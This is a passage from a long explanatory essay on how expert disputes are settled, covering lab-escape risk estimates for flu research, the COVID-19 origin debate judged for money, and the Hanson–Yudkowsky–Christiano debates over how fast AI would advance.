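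| **Chance that it spreads** | **5% to 60%** | **0.00025% to 0.003%** | **20,000** |
| **Chance of both** | **0.01% to 0.1%** | **less than once in 33 billion years** | **about 40 million** |

Fouchier called the risk negligible because his estimated interval between lab-caused pandemics was longer than the Earth's age of about 5 billion years. Natural flu pandemics, he noted, arrive about every 30 years, a yearly risk of about 3%. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, a dozen laboratories would add roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage points to that risk. By Fouchier's, the increase would be too small to measure.

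Most of the gap comes from what happens after somebody is infected, and two factors of 100 account for nearly all of that part. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed both. From clinical data on vaccines and oseltamivir, they estimated that treated patients would be five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They called the figure for quarantine unsupported and noted that it assumes someone detects the infection before it spreads.

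That assumption is a bigger problem than they spelled out. Fouchier multiplied the risk reductions from his safeguards as though each safeguard failed independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in twenty goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together cannot cut the risk more than twentyfold, however well each works. He credited them with a reduction of at least 500-fold. Correlated errors pose the same problem for quantum computers.

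Lipsitch and Inglesby had good answers on the early steps as well. By a standard statistical rule, seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%, close to the figure they had used. Laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan had all had accidental virus infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought the vaccine adjustment counted the same protection twice, because many of the workers in the federal records were already vaccinated against what they handled. In the three recent CDC accidents, staff had taken dangerous material out of the secure laboratory believing it was harmless, so that laboratory's protections could not help the people who received it.

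They were less convincing about how much a better laboratory lowers the risk. They agreed that Fouchier's precautions should reduce the estimate, but called his factor of 10 arbitrary and left the right number to impartial assessors. An estimate that ignores airtight cabinets is probably too high for his laboratory, though it may be about right for a less careful one.

For his last factor, Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that, if so, the experiments are also a worse guide to which wild viruses threaten people. In their example, only a quarter of the altered strains are dangerous to humans. The risk falls by three quarters but is still very high, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments direct officials to the wrong virus. They also pointed out that Fouchier had introduced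 his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

In April 2015, in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier agreed with his critics that his factor of 10 needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses under study, and that no safety measure could stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He did not revise his estimate, and he still rejected restrictions on this line of research.

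He was replying to *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015), which considered the risk from the whole field instead of one laboratory. If each of *n* laboratories has a probability *P* of an escaped infection each year, the chance of at least one in *y* years is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(*ny*). For 30 laboratories over ten years, this is 45% at the rate from the federal records and 0.03% at Fouchier's. Klotz, an analyst at a Washington arms control centre, multiplied the 0.03% by a 10% chance of a pandemic and 140 million deaths, and got 4,200 expected deaths.

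That argument against Fouchier uses one of his own numbers but leaves out his estimate of about one in 100,000 for the chance of spread. Including it brings the expected toll below one death. Fouchier made this objection, and said that only just over a handful of laboratories did such work.

It would take too long to learn from accident records which of the two estimates is right. Fouchier cited ten years of flu transmission studies without a recorded infection. Even if six laboratories had worked throughout, that would be only 60 laboratory-years, enough to rule out infection rates above about 5% per laboratory-year. Ruling out the disputed 0.2% would take about 1,500 laboratory-years without an infection, or more than a century of work at a dozen laboratories.

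### The two symposia

A week before the December 2014 symposium, five participants from both camps answered the same questions in Duprex, Fouchier and colleagues (2014), *Gain-of-function experiments*. They disagreed about the pause but largely agreed that the debate so far had been poor. Fouchier wrote that there had "hardly been a real debate", only tweets and one-liners. Imperiale complained that people had argued in print and online without sitting down in a room together. Duprex and Imperiale were hopeful that the camps could agree, while Lipsitch doubted that agreement would ever be complete. Fouchier expected that weighing risks against benefits would remain a judgement call because "neither the risks nor the benefits are truly quantifiable", though he published his own figure of 33 billion years about six weeks later.

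The two-day symposium brought many of these people together but had little effect on the leading opponents. According to a summary from his institution, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch wrote in Scientific American on 20 January 2015 that the work was "exceptionally risky and has little public health benefit", and he wanted it stopped altogether. Three days later Fouchier concluded that laboratories with precautions like his should restart the work.

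Meanwhile, the government had commissioned a formal assessment of risks and benefits from Rocco Casagrande's consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. Casagrande presented an updated analysis at the second symposium in March 2016. Both sides had asked for a neutral calculation, and Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed about the absolute risk. But speakers thought the data on laboratory safety were too thin to estimate it, according to the summary in the National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016).

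Charles Haas, one of the organisers, thought the assessors had given up too easily and could have used poor data to set upper and lower limits. Adam Finkel, a speaker, called "Is it safe?" a vapid question unless someone first states what level of risk would be acceptable. No such level existed, so even an agreed probability would not have produced a decision.

Philip Dormitzer, who summed up one session, thought there was consensus that some regulation was necessary, containment is imperfect and safer alternatives are desirable. Most of this was not new. Fouchier had already written in 2014 that people make errors and machines sometimes fail. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a 2016 commentary, found that a January meeting of the biosecurity board had also produced few new ideas, except from ethicists. The symposia seem to have done more to clarify what a policy would need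 than to bring the two estimates together.

### The rules of 2017 and the pandemic

The board advised the government to lift the pause once it had a system for reviewing such work. The health department did so in December 2017, as described in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. A committee in the department would review proposals to create "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were pathogens that researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that were likely both to spread widely in people and to cause serious illness or death. The definition left out viruses found in nature, and the framework did not use the phrase "gain of function". Argument had influenced what was regulated, as the definition was close to the one Lipsitch and Inglesby had proposed three years earlier.

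The committee conducted its first two reviews, of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's bird flu projects, in private. Casadevall, who had opposed the pause, criticised the secrecy in a 2020 editorial. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews before the work began and to require senior officials to approve the work. Casadevall had disagreed with them about whether to stop the research, but all three wanted the government to review it more openly.

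The COVID-19 pandemic then drew politicians into the argument. At hearings in 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused Fauci of having funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and Fauci denied that the experiments counted. The answer depended on two points that the 2014 wording had left open: whether "SARS viruses" included close relatives of the virus that causes SARS, and whether the hybrid viruses made in Wuhan were more dangerous than the one they were built from. Scientists disagreed on both, and Evans said of gain-of-function research that "no one agrees on what it is."

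Whether the pandemic began in a laboratory is a separate dispute, but the suspicion that it did brought in legislators. Republicans introduced bills in Congress and in several states, and Florida passed a law in 2023. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued its own stricter policy, which widened the range of experiments that needed outside review and was to take effect a year later. That September, 14 of the 15 members of a Senate committee voted for Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which would give an independent board power over federal funding.

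The timing suggests that events, more than argument, determined when policy changed. The biosecurity board approved a proposed framework for overseeing potentially dangerous research in June 2007, but the government adopted nothing until the ferret papers forced it to act almost five years later. The 2014 pause followed Lipsitch's campaign, but also a summer of accidents. The risk estimates, by contrast, had been in print since 2015 without leading to a ban. Argument had more influence on what the rules contained, at least until 2020, when the experts lost much of their control over the terms. In late 2024 Evans, who had drafted the Cambridge statement, suggested that the two old camps set aside their dispute and oppose Paul's bill together.

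### The ban of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement for the 2024 policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July and superseded the federal rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

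The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work on a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist treatments or vaccines, and recreating an extinct agent. Work with only the potential to lead to such an outcome can receive funding after an independent federal body has reviewed it. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

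Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. Purely computational work and the development of essential medical products are mostly exempt.

The ban does not settle the old dispute over numbers. It contains no estimate of how likely an escape is, only the assertion that in some clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks. It is also much wider than the Cambridge side had asked for. Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted a moratorium on a small class of viruses that were both virulent and transmissible, until someone had assessed the risk. Under the new definition, one of the seven changes can be enough, in any organism that harms people, animals or plants, if the possible consequences are serious.

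The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the purpose was to "put a chill on" infectious disease research of all kinds, according to an excerpt in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

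Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, also had reservations. He said the ways agencies might apply the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Both are possible because the policy depends heavily on judging what counts as a serious consequence, and the researcher who wants the grant makes that judgement first. Under a lenient reading, a researcher could declare almost any project harmless, and the review body is allowed to check no more than a quarter of such declarations each year. A strict reading could stop ordinary studies of drug resistance.

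## The origin of COVID-19: a judged debate for money

In the winter of 2023–24, two people debated for some 15 hours whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. Each side had staked $100,000, and both had accepted the two judges. The question concerns a past event rather than the feasibility of a technology, but the debate's unusual format makes it a useful comparison. The debates between Drexler and Smalley and between Kalai and Harrow had no judges.

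### The bet

The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions with explicit probabilities. Its method starts with the odds between two explanations and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 against anyone who disputed its findings.

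Peter Miller, a programmer who had researched the question in his spare time, accepted. He was more than 90% sure that the virus had a natural origin. He had never taken part in a debate, and the stake was a large part of his savings. The money mattered much less to Wilf, who had sold a company to PayPal for $169 million.

The fullest account is Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes for a $1,000 fee. The two sides advertised for judges on a forum for his readers and chose Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur trained in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The three video sessions covered the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides spoke for an hour and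 a half and then took questions for three hours. The judges also sent written questions between sessions. Each judge could rule for either side or declare a draw. Kantrowitz's science court would have worked much the same way, except that its judges would have reported on separate factual claims instead of naming a winner.

### The market and the laboratory

Miller's main evidence was where the outbreak appeared. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at the Huanan Seafood Market, about six miles from the institute, and about half of the first 40 patients had links to the market. Positive samples clustered in the corner where traders sold wild animals, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. About one Wuhan resident in 10,000 worked at the market, so Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear there at one in 10,000.

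Wilf thought the virus had spread unnoticed for weeks before an infected person carried it into a crowded, badly ventilated market, and that doctors then found cases linked to the market because they were looking for them. Miller replied that infections doubled about every three and a half days, so a start four weeks earlier would have produced 2⁸, or 256, times as many cases. He also said that officials began looking for market links only on 30 December, too late to bias the earliest cases. Wilf pointed out that a later outbreak in Beijing had also started at a seafood market, one with no wildlife for sale. Miller blamed imported frozen fish for that outbreak.

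The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place for the session on genetics. He focused on the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein. A human enzyme cuts the protein there, which helps the virus infect the airways. None of about 1,500 related viruses has such a site. In 2018 the Wuhan institute and the University of North Carolina had submitted a grant proposal called DEFUSE to add these sites to bat viruses. The funder rejected it, but Deigin thought the institute had gone ahead anyway.

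Miller answered that the institute had no known virus close enough to COVID-19 to start from, and that under the application the engineering would have taken place in North Carolina. The site was also an unusual version that virologists would have expected to work poorly.

### The ruling

Both judges ruled for a natural origin. Stansifer explained his decision in about 30,000 words and van Treuren in 10,000. Each added a Bayesian calculation but put limited trust in it. Van Treuren thought such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", and Stansifer said he attempted one only because he had criticised Rootclaim's at length.

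Miller later compared the calculations side by side, regrouping some of Stansifer's figures to make them comparable. Van Treuren's gives odds of about 280 to 1 for a natural origin, or 99.6%, and Stansifer's about 1,300 to 1, or 99.9%. Van Treuren put the chance that the institute secretly held a suitable starting virus at 1%. Stansifer thought a cover-up would have had a one in ten chance of lasting. Both counted the furin site as evidence for a leak, van Treuren by a factor of about 4 and Stansifer by a factor of 20.

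The market evidence decided the result. Without it, van Treuren's figures would favour a leak by about 3.5 to 1 and Stansifer's by 1.5 to 1. The probability that a leaked virus would surface first at that market was therefore the closest thing to a crux. The table shows the odds for a natural origin when only this probability changes.

| Chance that a leak would first surface at the market | Van Treuren | Stansifer |
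|---|---|---|
| The judge's own figure (0.04% and 0.01%) | 280 to 1 | 1,300 to 1 |
| 1% | 11 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 4% | 2.8 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

Rootclaim's own estimate ranged from 0.4% to 4% in the first session and rose to 10% by the third. After the ruling, Wilf insisted only that a figure below 1% was overconfident. Combining 1% with the judges' other numbers still gives odds of more than ten to one in favour of a natural origin.

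Wilf also disputed the other half of the ratio, the chance that a natural outbreak in Wuhan would start at this market. One judge had put it at 40% and the other at 20%. Miller had argued for 40% because 7 of the 17 Wuhan shops known to sell wildlife were there. Wilf said the figure should be below 3%, since the 2003 SARS virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and food handlers. Using 3% for a natural outbreak and 1% for a leak would bring both judges close to even odds. The objection is serious, but it depends on Wilf being right about both numbers, and Miller's count of shops is better evidence for Wuhan than the history of a different outbreak.

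### How multiplied odds become extreme

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. Fouchier's estimate of laboratory risk had the same weakness, because he multiplied the effects of safeguards that depended on each other. Miller estimated a 4% risk of losing his money by assuming that each of the two judges had an independent 20% chance of ruling for a leak. But both judges were watching the same debate, and his biggest fear was that he would perform badly, which could have swayed both of them.

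Pieces of evidence can depend on each other in the same way. Miller put the chance that an engineer would choose the furin site's unusual core at one in ten, and the chance that the engineer would add the extra building block in front of it at one in twenty, for a combined chance of one in 200. But a scientist deliberately testing unusual sites might well do both. If the second choice had an even chance once the first was made, the combined figure would be one in 20. Such errors multiply, so if each of twenty factors is three times too strong, their product is about 3.5 billion times too strong.

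Miller showed a slide that multiplied about twenty such steps and put the chance of a leak at one in 5 × 10²⁵. He told Alexander afterwards that he had been mocking Rootclaim's method, and Alexander accepts in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that the numbers were "100% trolling". But Miller later admitted that he had probably counted the difficulty of keeping a leak secret several times.

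Rootclaim chose more moderate numbers, none above 50 in Miller's comparison, but they still multiply to about ten million to one for a leak. Two of them are probably not independent. Rootclaim counted the lack of any wildlife trader with a documented infection as 6.6 to 1 for a leak and the lack of an infected animal as 4 to 1, or about 26 to 1 together. If Chinese officials withheld what they found at the market, that one decision would explain both gaps.

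In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf argued that Rootclaim lost because it had deliberately made its opponent's case as strong as possible and Miller had not done the same. He thought the judges had landed somewhere between the two sides' numbers, which favored Miller because his were extreme. He compared Miller's one-in-10,000 figure to a billion-to-one DNA match, where a mix-up at the laboratory is far more likely than a coincidence. Alexander agreed and, partly for this reason, made his own figure for the market twenty times weaker. But he warned against taking such caution too far, because someone who lists a hundred ways the sun might fail to rise and gives each a 1% chance will conclude that it probably won't rise.

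The likelihood ratios being multiplied can also be wrong themselves. Early samples of the virus belonged to two main strains, and Miller argued that each had jumped separately from animals to people, drawing partly on a 2022 paper in *Science* by Jonathan Pekar and 28 co-authors. According to Econ Journal Watch's *Michael Weissman on Lab Leak and Science*, Angus McCowan found a basic error in the paper, and correcting it makes a single jump more likely than two. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* compares the mistake to weighing the chance that one burglary suspect drives a car against the chance that another drives a blue Toyota. The judges gave the strains no weight in their calculations, so the correction doesn't change their results.

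### Who changed their mind

Wilf accepted the ruling but became more confident that it was wrong. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a leak a higher probability than its first one had. Wilf offered Miller a rematch, and Miller declined. Miller had also started out sure and remained so, calling the leak theory "almost certainly" false after the debate.

Some spectators changed their estimates substantially. Alexander's probability of a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90%. Two commenters on online forums said their probability of a lab leak fell from around 70% to below 10%, though one of them had watched only parts of the debate. Another thought Miller had argued better but had used sophistry. People who post about changing their minds are not a representative sample of the audience.

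The closest thing to an audience survey came from Manifold, a prediction market where people bet on the outcome of events. Traders at first gave Rootclaim a 70% chance of winning the debate, but they moved steadily towards Miller as the videos came out. Over the same period, a separate market on whether the virus had leaked from a lab fell only from about 70% to 60%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that traders may have thought Miller was the better debater without thinking he was right, or that most traders in the larger lab-leak market may not have watched the debate.

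### Preparation and stamina

Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study, and he had slides ready for almost any objection. In his closing argument, Wilf said Miller probably knew more about the virus's origin than anyone in the world. Wilf later asked that any future debate be in writing, with regular feedback from the judges.

The live format let at least one error through. Miller argued that growing the virus in a laboratory would have left telltale mutations. He later conceded that this was wrong for mice engineered to carry the human receptor, which the Wuhan institute had used. An opponent with a week to reply might have caught the error. But neither judge gave the point any weight in their calculations, and the market argument, which decided the case, was simple enough for Wilf to answer at length. The judges also spent most of their 100 hours outside the live debate, checking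 claims and writing. Alexander supported the change to a written format but doubted that it would have altered the result.

A second debate on the same question supports the objection more strongly. In July 2024, in New York, the science writer Matt Ridley argued for a laboratory origin against the virologist Stephen Goldstein and won, according to a Biosafety Now report whose author favours Ridley's side. The two debates took place within months of each other and had opposite winners, so the wrong side won at least one of them.

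The money at stake gave both sides a reason to prepare and to pay qualified judges. The judges had to publish their reasons, so anyone can trace the ruling to one disputed number. But the format is hard to repeat. Wilf had agreed to a similar bet with Steve Kirsch, a millionaire who campaigns against vaccines, and a year later they were still arguing over who should judge it. Alexander thinks the format only works on questions where many intelligent people are still undecided.

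### Experts, forecasters and governments

Other informed groups leaned the same way as the judges. Superforecasters working with the Good Judgment Project settled on a 75% probability of a natural origin at about the time of the ruling. They listed the Rootclaim debate among ten sources they had found especially interesting, so their view is not fully independent of it. In early 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists in 47 countries, who also favoured a natural origin, although critics questioned the survey's methods. But in a poll of Americans that Alexander cites, 66% believed in a leak and 16% in a natural origin.

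In June 2025, after three years of work, the World Health Organization's 27-member advisory group called an animal origin the best-supported hypothesis. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that the group cautioned that the origin would remain inconclusive without more data. China had not shared much of what the group needed to assess a laboratory leak. The group also found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately manipulated the virus in a laboratory, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2025).

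At least some American agencies have moved the other way. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with "low confidence", according to a BBC report quoted in Turley's *L.A. Times Columnist Renews Attacks on the Lab-Leak Theory* (2025). That year the White House put up a web page, *Lab Leak* (2025), that presents the matter as settled. But The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reported in June 2026 that the intelligence agencies were still divided.

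The files released that month included a May 2020 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research for the US government. Its analysts gave equal weight to three explanations: natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a modified one. Although U.S. Right to Know campaigns on the issue, it acknowledges in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that the report did not conclude that a leak had happened. The group also covers the testimony of James Erdman, a CIA officer who told senators that managers had overridden analysts who favoured a leak. The CIA dismissed his testimony as "dishonest political theater".

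The best-known person to have changed his mind recently is Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to the pandemic. He told CNN in August 2026 that he now thought a lab leak was the most likely explanation, though he had considered a natural outbreak almost certain when he took the job. According to Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, he attributed the change to information, not to any debate.

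## How fast AI would advance: Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, began arguing about how AI would advance once machines could think as well as people. Both expected such machines, probably this century, and thought they would transform the world.

Yudkowsky expected one project to build an AI that improved itself until it left everybody else behind. Hanson expected many firms to improve AI together, buying from and copying one another, so that the whole economy sped up and no single firm took most of the gains. If one project jumps ahead in a week, its makers get a single chance to give the AI acceptable goals, whereas a change that takes years and involves many companies gives people time to notice and correct mistakes. Hanson still expected an economy with thinking machines to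 grow far faster than today's.

### The blog exchange of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued in more than 50 posts from June to December. Yudkowsky used the word "FOOM" for a huge jump in one AI's ability over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own program would get better at rewriting programs, so each gain would help to produce the next. Human engineers improve their tools, but their brains stay the same. His main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thought better algorithms explained most of the difference in ability.

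Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the jump would stay inside one project. First, he thought hardware would not hold an AI back. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's if it had the right program, so an AI that found better algorithms would not have to wait for more chips. Second, he thought improvements would be hard to pass on. Every AI project he saw at conferences used a different design. He argued that even two AIs of the same design, if they learned about apples separately, would each store that knowledge in a form the other could not read.

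Hanson argued from economic history. He said that most useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users, and that powerful new designs are rare. Technologies also tend to start out in many incompatible versions and then settle on one, so he expected AI developers to standardise and share parts. He distrusted theories that only explained the past, because people can't easily tell a real explanation from one fitted afterwards. He therefore preferred standard economic ideas, which had already made successful predictions, to Yudkowsky's new account of intelligence.

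Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most concretely about Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand as logical statements. Hanson thought AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, and he found Cyc promising. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in the program with a random label to test what it could still do. He thought Cyc might still be able to count, but would contain no knowledge about the real world.

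### The live rematch of 2011

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued, against Hanson, that whoever started an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. One listener typed up much of Yudkowsky's side in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* because it stated his position so concisely.

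The audience voted before and after the debate. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky's support fell from 45 to 32 and his own fell from 40 to 33. Hanson won on the change in votes because he lost fewer. According to the recording, more people were undecided afterward. If Hanson's figures are percentages, the undecided share rose from 15% to 35%.

Hanson put his victory in quotation marks and said that contrarians usually win such votes. He had beaten the economist Bryan Caplan in the same way, by narrowing Caplan's lead from 42–10 before their debate to 25–20 after it.

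People who hear a good case for each side can reasonably become less sure, which is neither convergence nor entrenchment. But the vote can't show whether the audience weighed the arguments or couldn't follow them. One reader of Hanson's report doubted that 90 minutes was enough, because he had needed at least 20 hours to read the blog exchange.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each made small concessions, but neither changed his mind about the motion. Yudkowsky granted that chess programmers had benefited from sharing techniques. In a later summary, Hanson accepted that Cyc still did not learn fast and that its makers might have chosen the wrong content or format.

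### Scoring the old claims

In 2023 a blogger reread the collected exchange, about 700 pages including the 2011 debate and later essays, to see whose predictions had held up. For each topic he asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. He found it painful to search for clear predictions, and he concluded that readers should probably ignore anyone who boasts of a good record without pointing to specific forecasts.

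He judged Yudkowsky the clear winner on Cyc. He also gave Yudkowsky some credit for expecting AI to arrive before anybody could scan a human brain and run it on a computer, which Hanson had thought slightly more likely to come first. Overall he thought Hanson had done a little better, but people who replied challenged him on three of the most important topics.

Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". Researchers usually date the rise of deep learning to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. Its makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months. One respondent supported Yudkowsky with a thought experiment, arguing that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from later papers, such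 as the 2017 one behind today's language models, than from modern chips. Another pointed out that a trained language model can run on a laptop, though training it takes far more computing power. The blogger answered that the laptop models were much weaker and could not keep learning.

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that progress had needed so much computing because of the researchers' limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. That could be true, but it would fit any amount of spending on chips. Hanson's forecast of how AI would develop was clearly better.

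In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a well-designed AI doesn't need accumulated human knowledge. Hanson called it very small evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models have since learned from a large share of everything people have written, which could be taken as support for Hanson. But they don't match his hopes for Cyc, a project that relied on people entering knowledge by hand.

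Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that in the original debate he had argued for simple systems that generalise widely, using the example that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". The blogger searched the document for "car" and "cortex" and did not find the argument.

Developers have largely standardised on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text alike. The blogger thought this made Hanson entirely right. One reply took the opposite view, arguing that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse very little of the old one. Averaging two trained networks can combine what they know, but generally only if they started from the same partly trained network. So methods have spread easily, as Hanson expected, while one AI's learned knowledge is harder to move into another, as Yudkowsky expected. The methods probably matter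 more to whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shared much of Yudkowsky's worry about AI but disagreed with him about how takeoff would happen. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. He argued that a slow takeoff means faster progress in the years before superintelligence. In his view, AI that is mediocre at research will exist before AI that is excellent at it, and companies will already be using the mediocre AI to make money and speed up their work.

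Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, in a written chat that his institute later published. He agreed that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have much effect. He noted that an hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their pile was almost ready but produced hardly any power, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes.

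Christiano predicted AI progress by looking at how results in a field had improved with effort, then checking how fast effort was growing. Yudkowsky listed developments that he thought had broken such trends, including the Go program AlphaGo and the transformer, and Christiano denied that either had. When Yudkowsky insisted that AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano, Christiano asked him to name a future result that would.

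That proved very hard. Yudkowsky expected the sudden jump only above some high level of ability, so his theory and Christiano's gave roughly the same predictions for the next few years. They also interpreted new results differently. In October Yudkowsky called one finding an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. In November he said that EfficientZero, a program reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the report was true.

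A reader asked 35 others where they stood before and after reading one instalment, on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). The average moved from 5.2 to 6.1 and the median from 5 to 7. This is weak evidence, because the readers chose to respond and may have misremembered their earlier view. The format may also explain part of the shift. One respondent observed that Yudkowsky had spent the time giving arguments, while Christiano was mostly describing his beliefs in order to find a bet.

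### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question on which their forecasts differed: whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano recorded the forecasts in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at that contest. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, had said at least 16%.

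Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit", meaning that an observer should double the odds on his view relative to Christiano's. Rootclaim used the same method of updating by likelihood ratios. The ratio of Yudkowsky's probability to Christiano's is 16 to 8, or 2, for a gold medal and 84 to 92, or 0.91, for no gold medal. The table shows how each outcome should change the views of three readers.

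| Initial confidence in Yudkowsky over Christiano | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

Yudkowsky stood to gain much more than he could lose, because both men thought the event unlikely and he gave it the higher probability. A reader commenting on Christiano's post illustrated the stakes with play money, starting each man with 1,000 units. If Yudkowsky wins, he ends up with about twice as much as Christiano. If Christiano wins, he ends up only 8% ahead.

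The terms were imprecise at first. Yudkowsky had talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. According to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later asked for the prediction market on the question to use his version.

In July 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level score of its own within days. Each company's system solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was the hardest that year by Christiano's rule. He had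 put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

So an undecided reader should have moved from 50% to about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour, or a little further if his "at least 16%" meant 20% or more. That is a real change, but a small one for a dispute this size. The result surprised both men, and a forecaster who had said 50% would have deserved three times as much credit as Yudkowsky. It is also better evidence about how soon AI would become capable than about whether its abilities would jump suddenly. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so there had been signs that a gold was coming.

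Christiano had also written in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, a more precise commitment than most people in these disputes have made.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Both sides had always thought the decisive question was what happens when AI starts to speed up AI research. By the time of the Olympiad result, it was becoming possible to measure this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and began as a team inside Christiano's research centre, studied the question at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on performance, computing and staffing.

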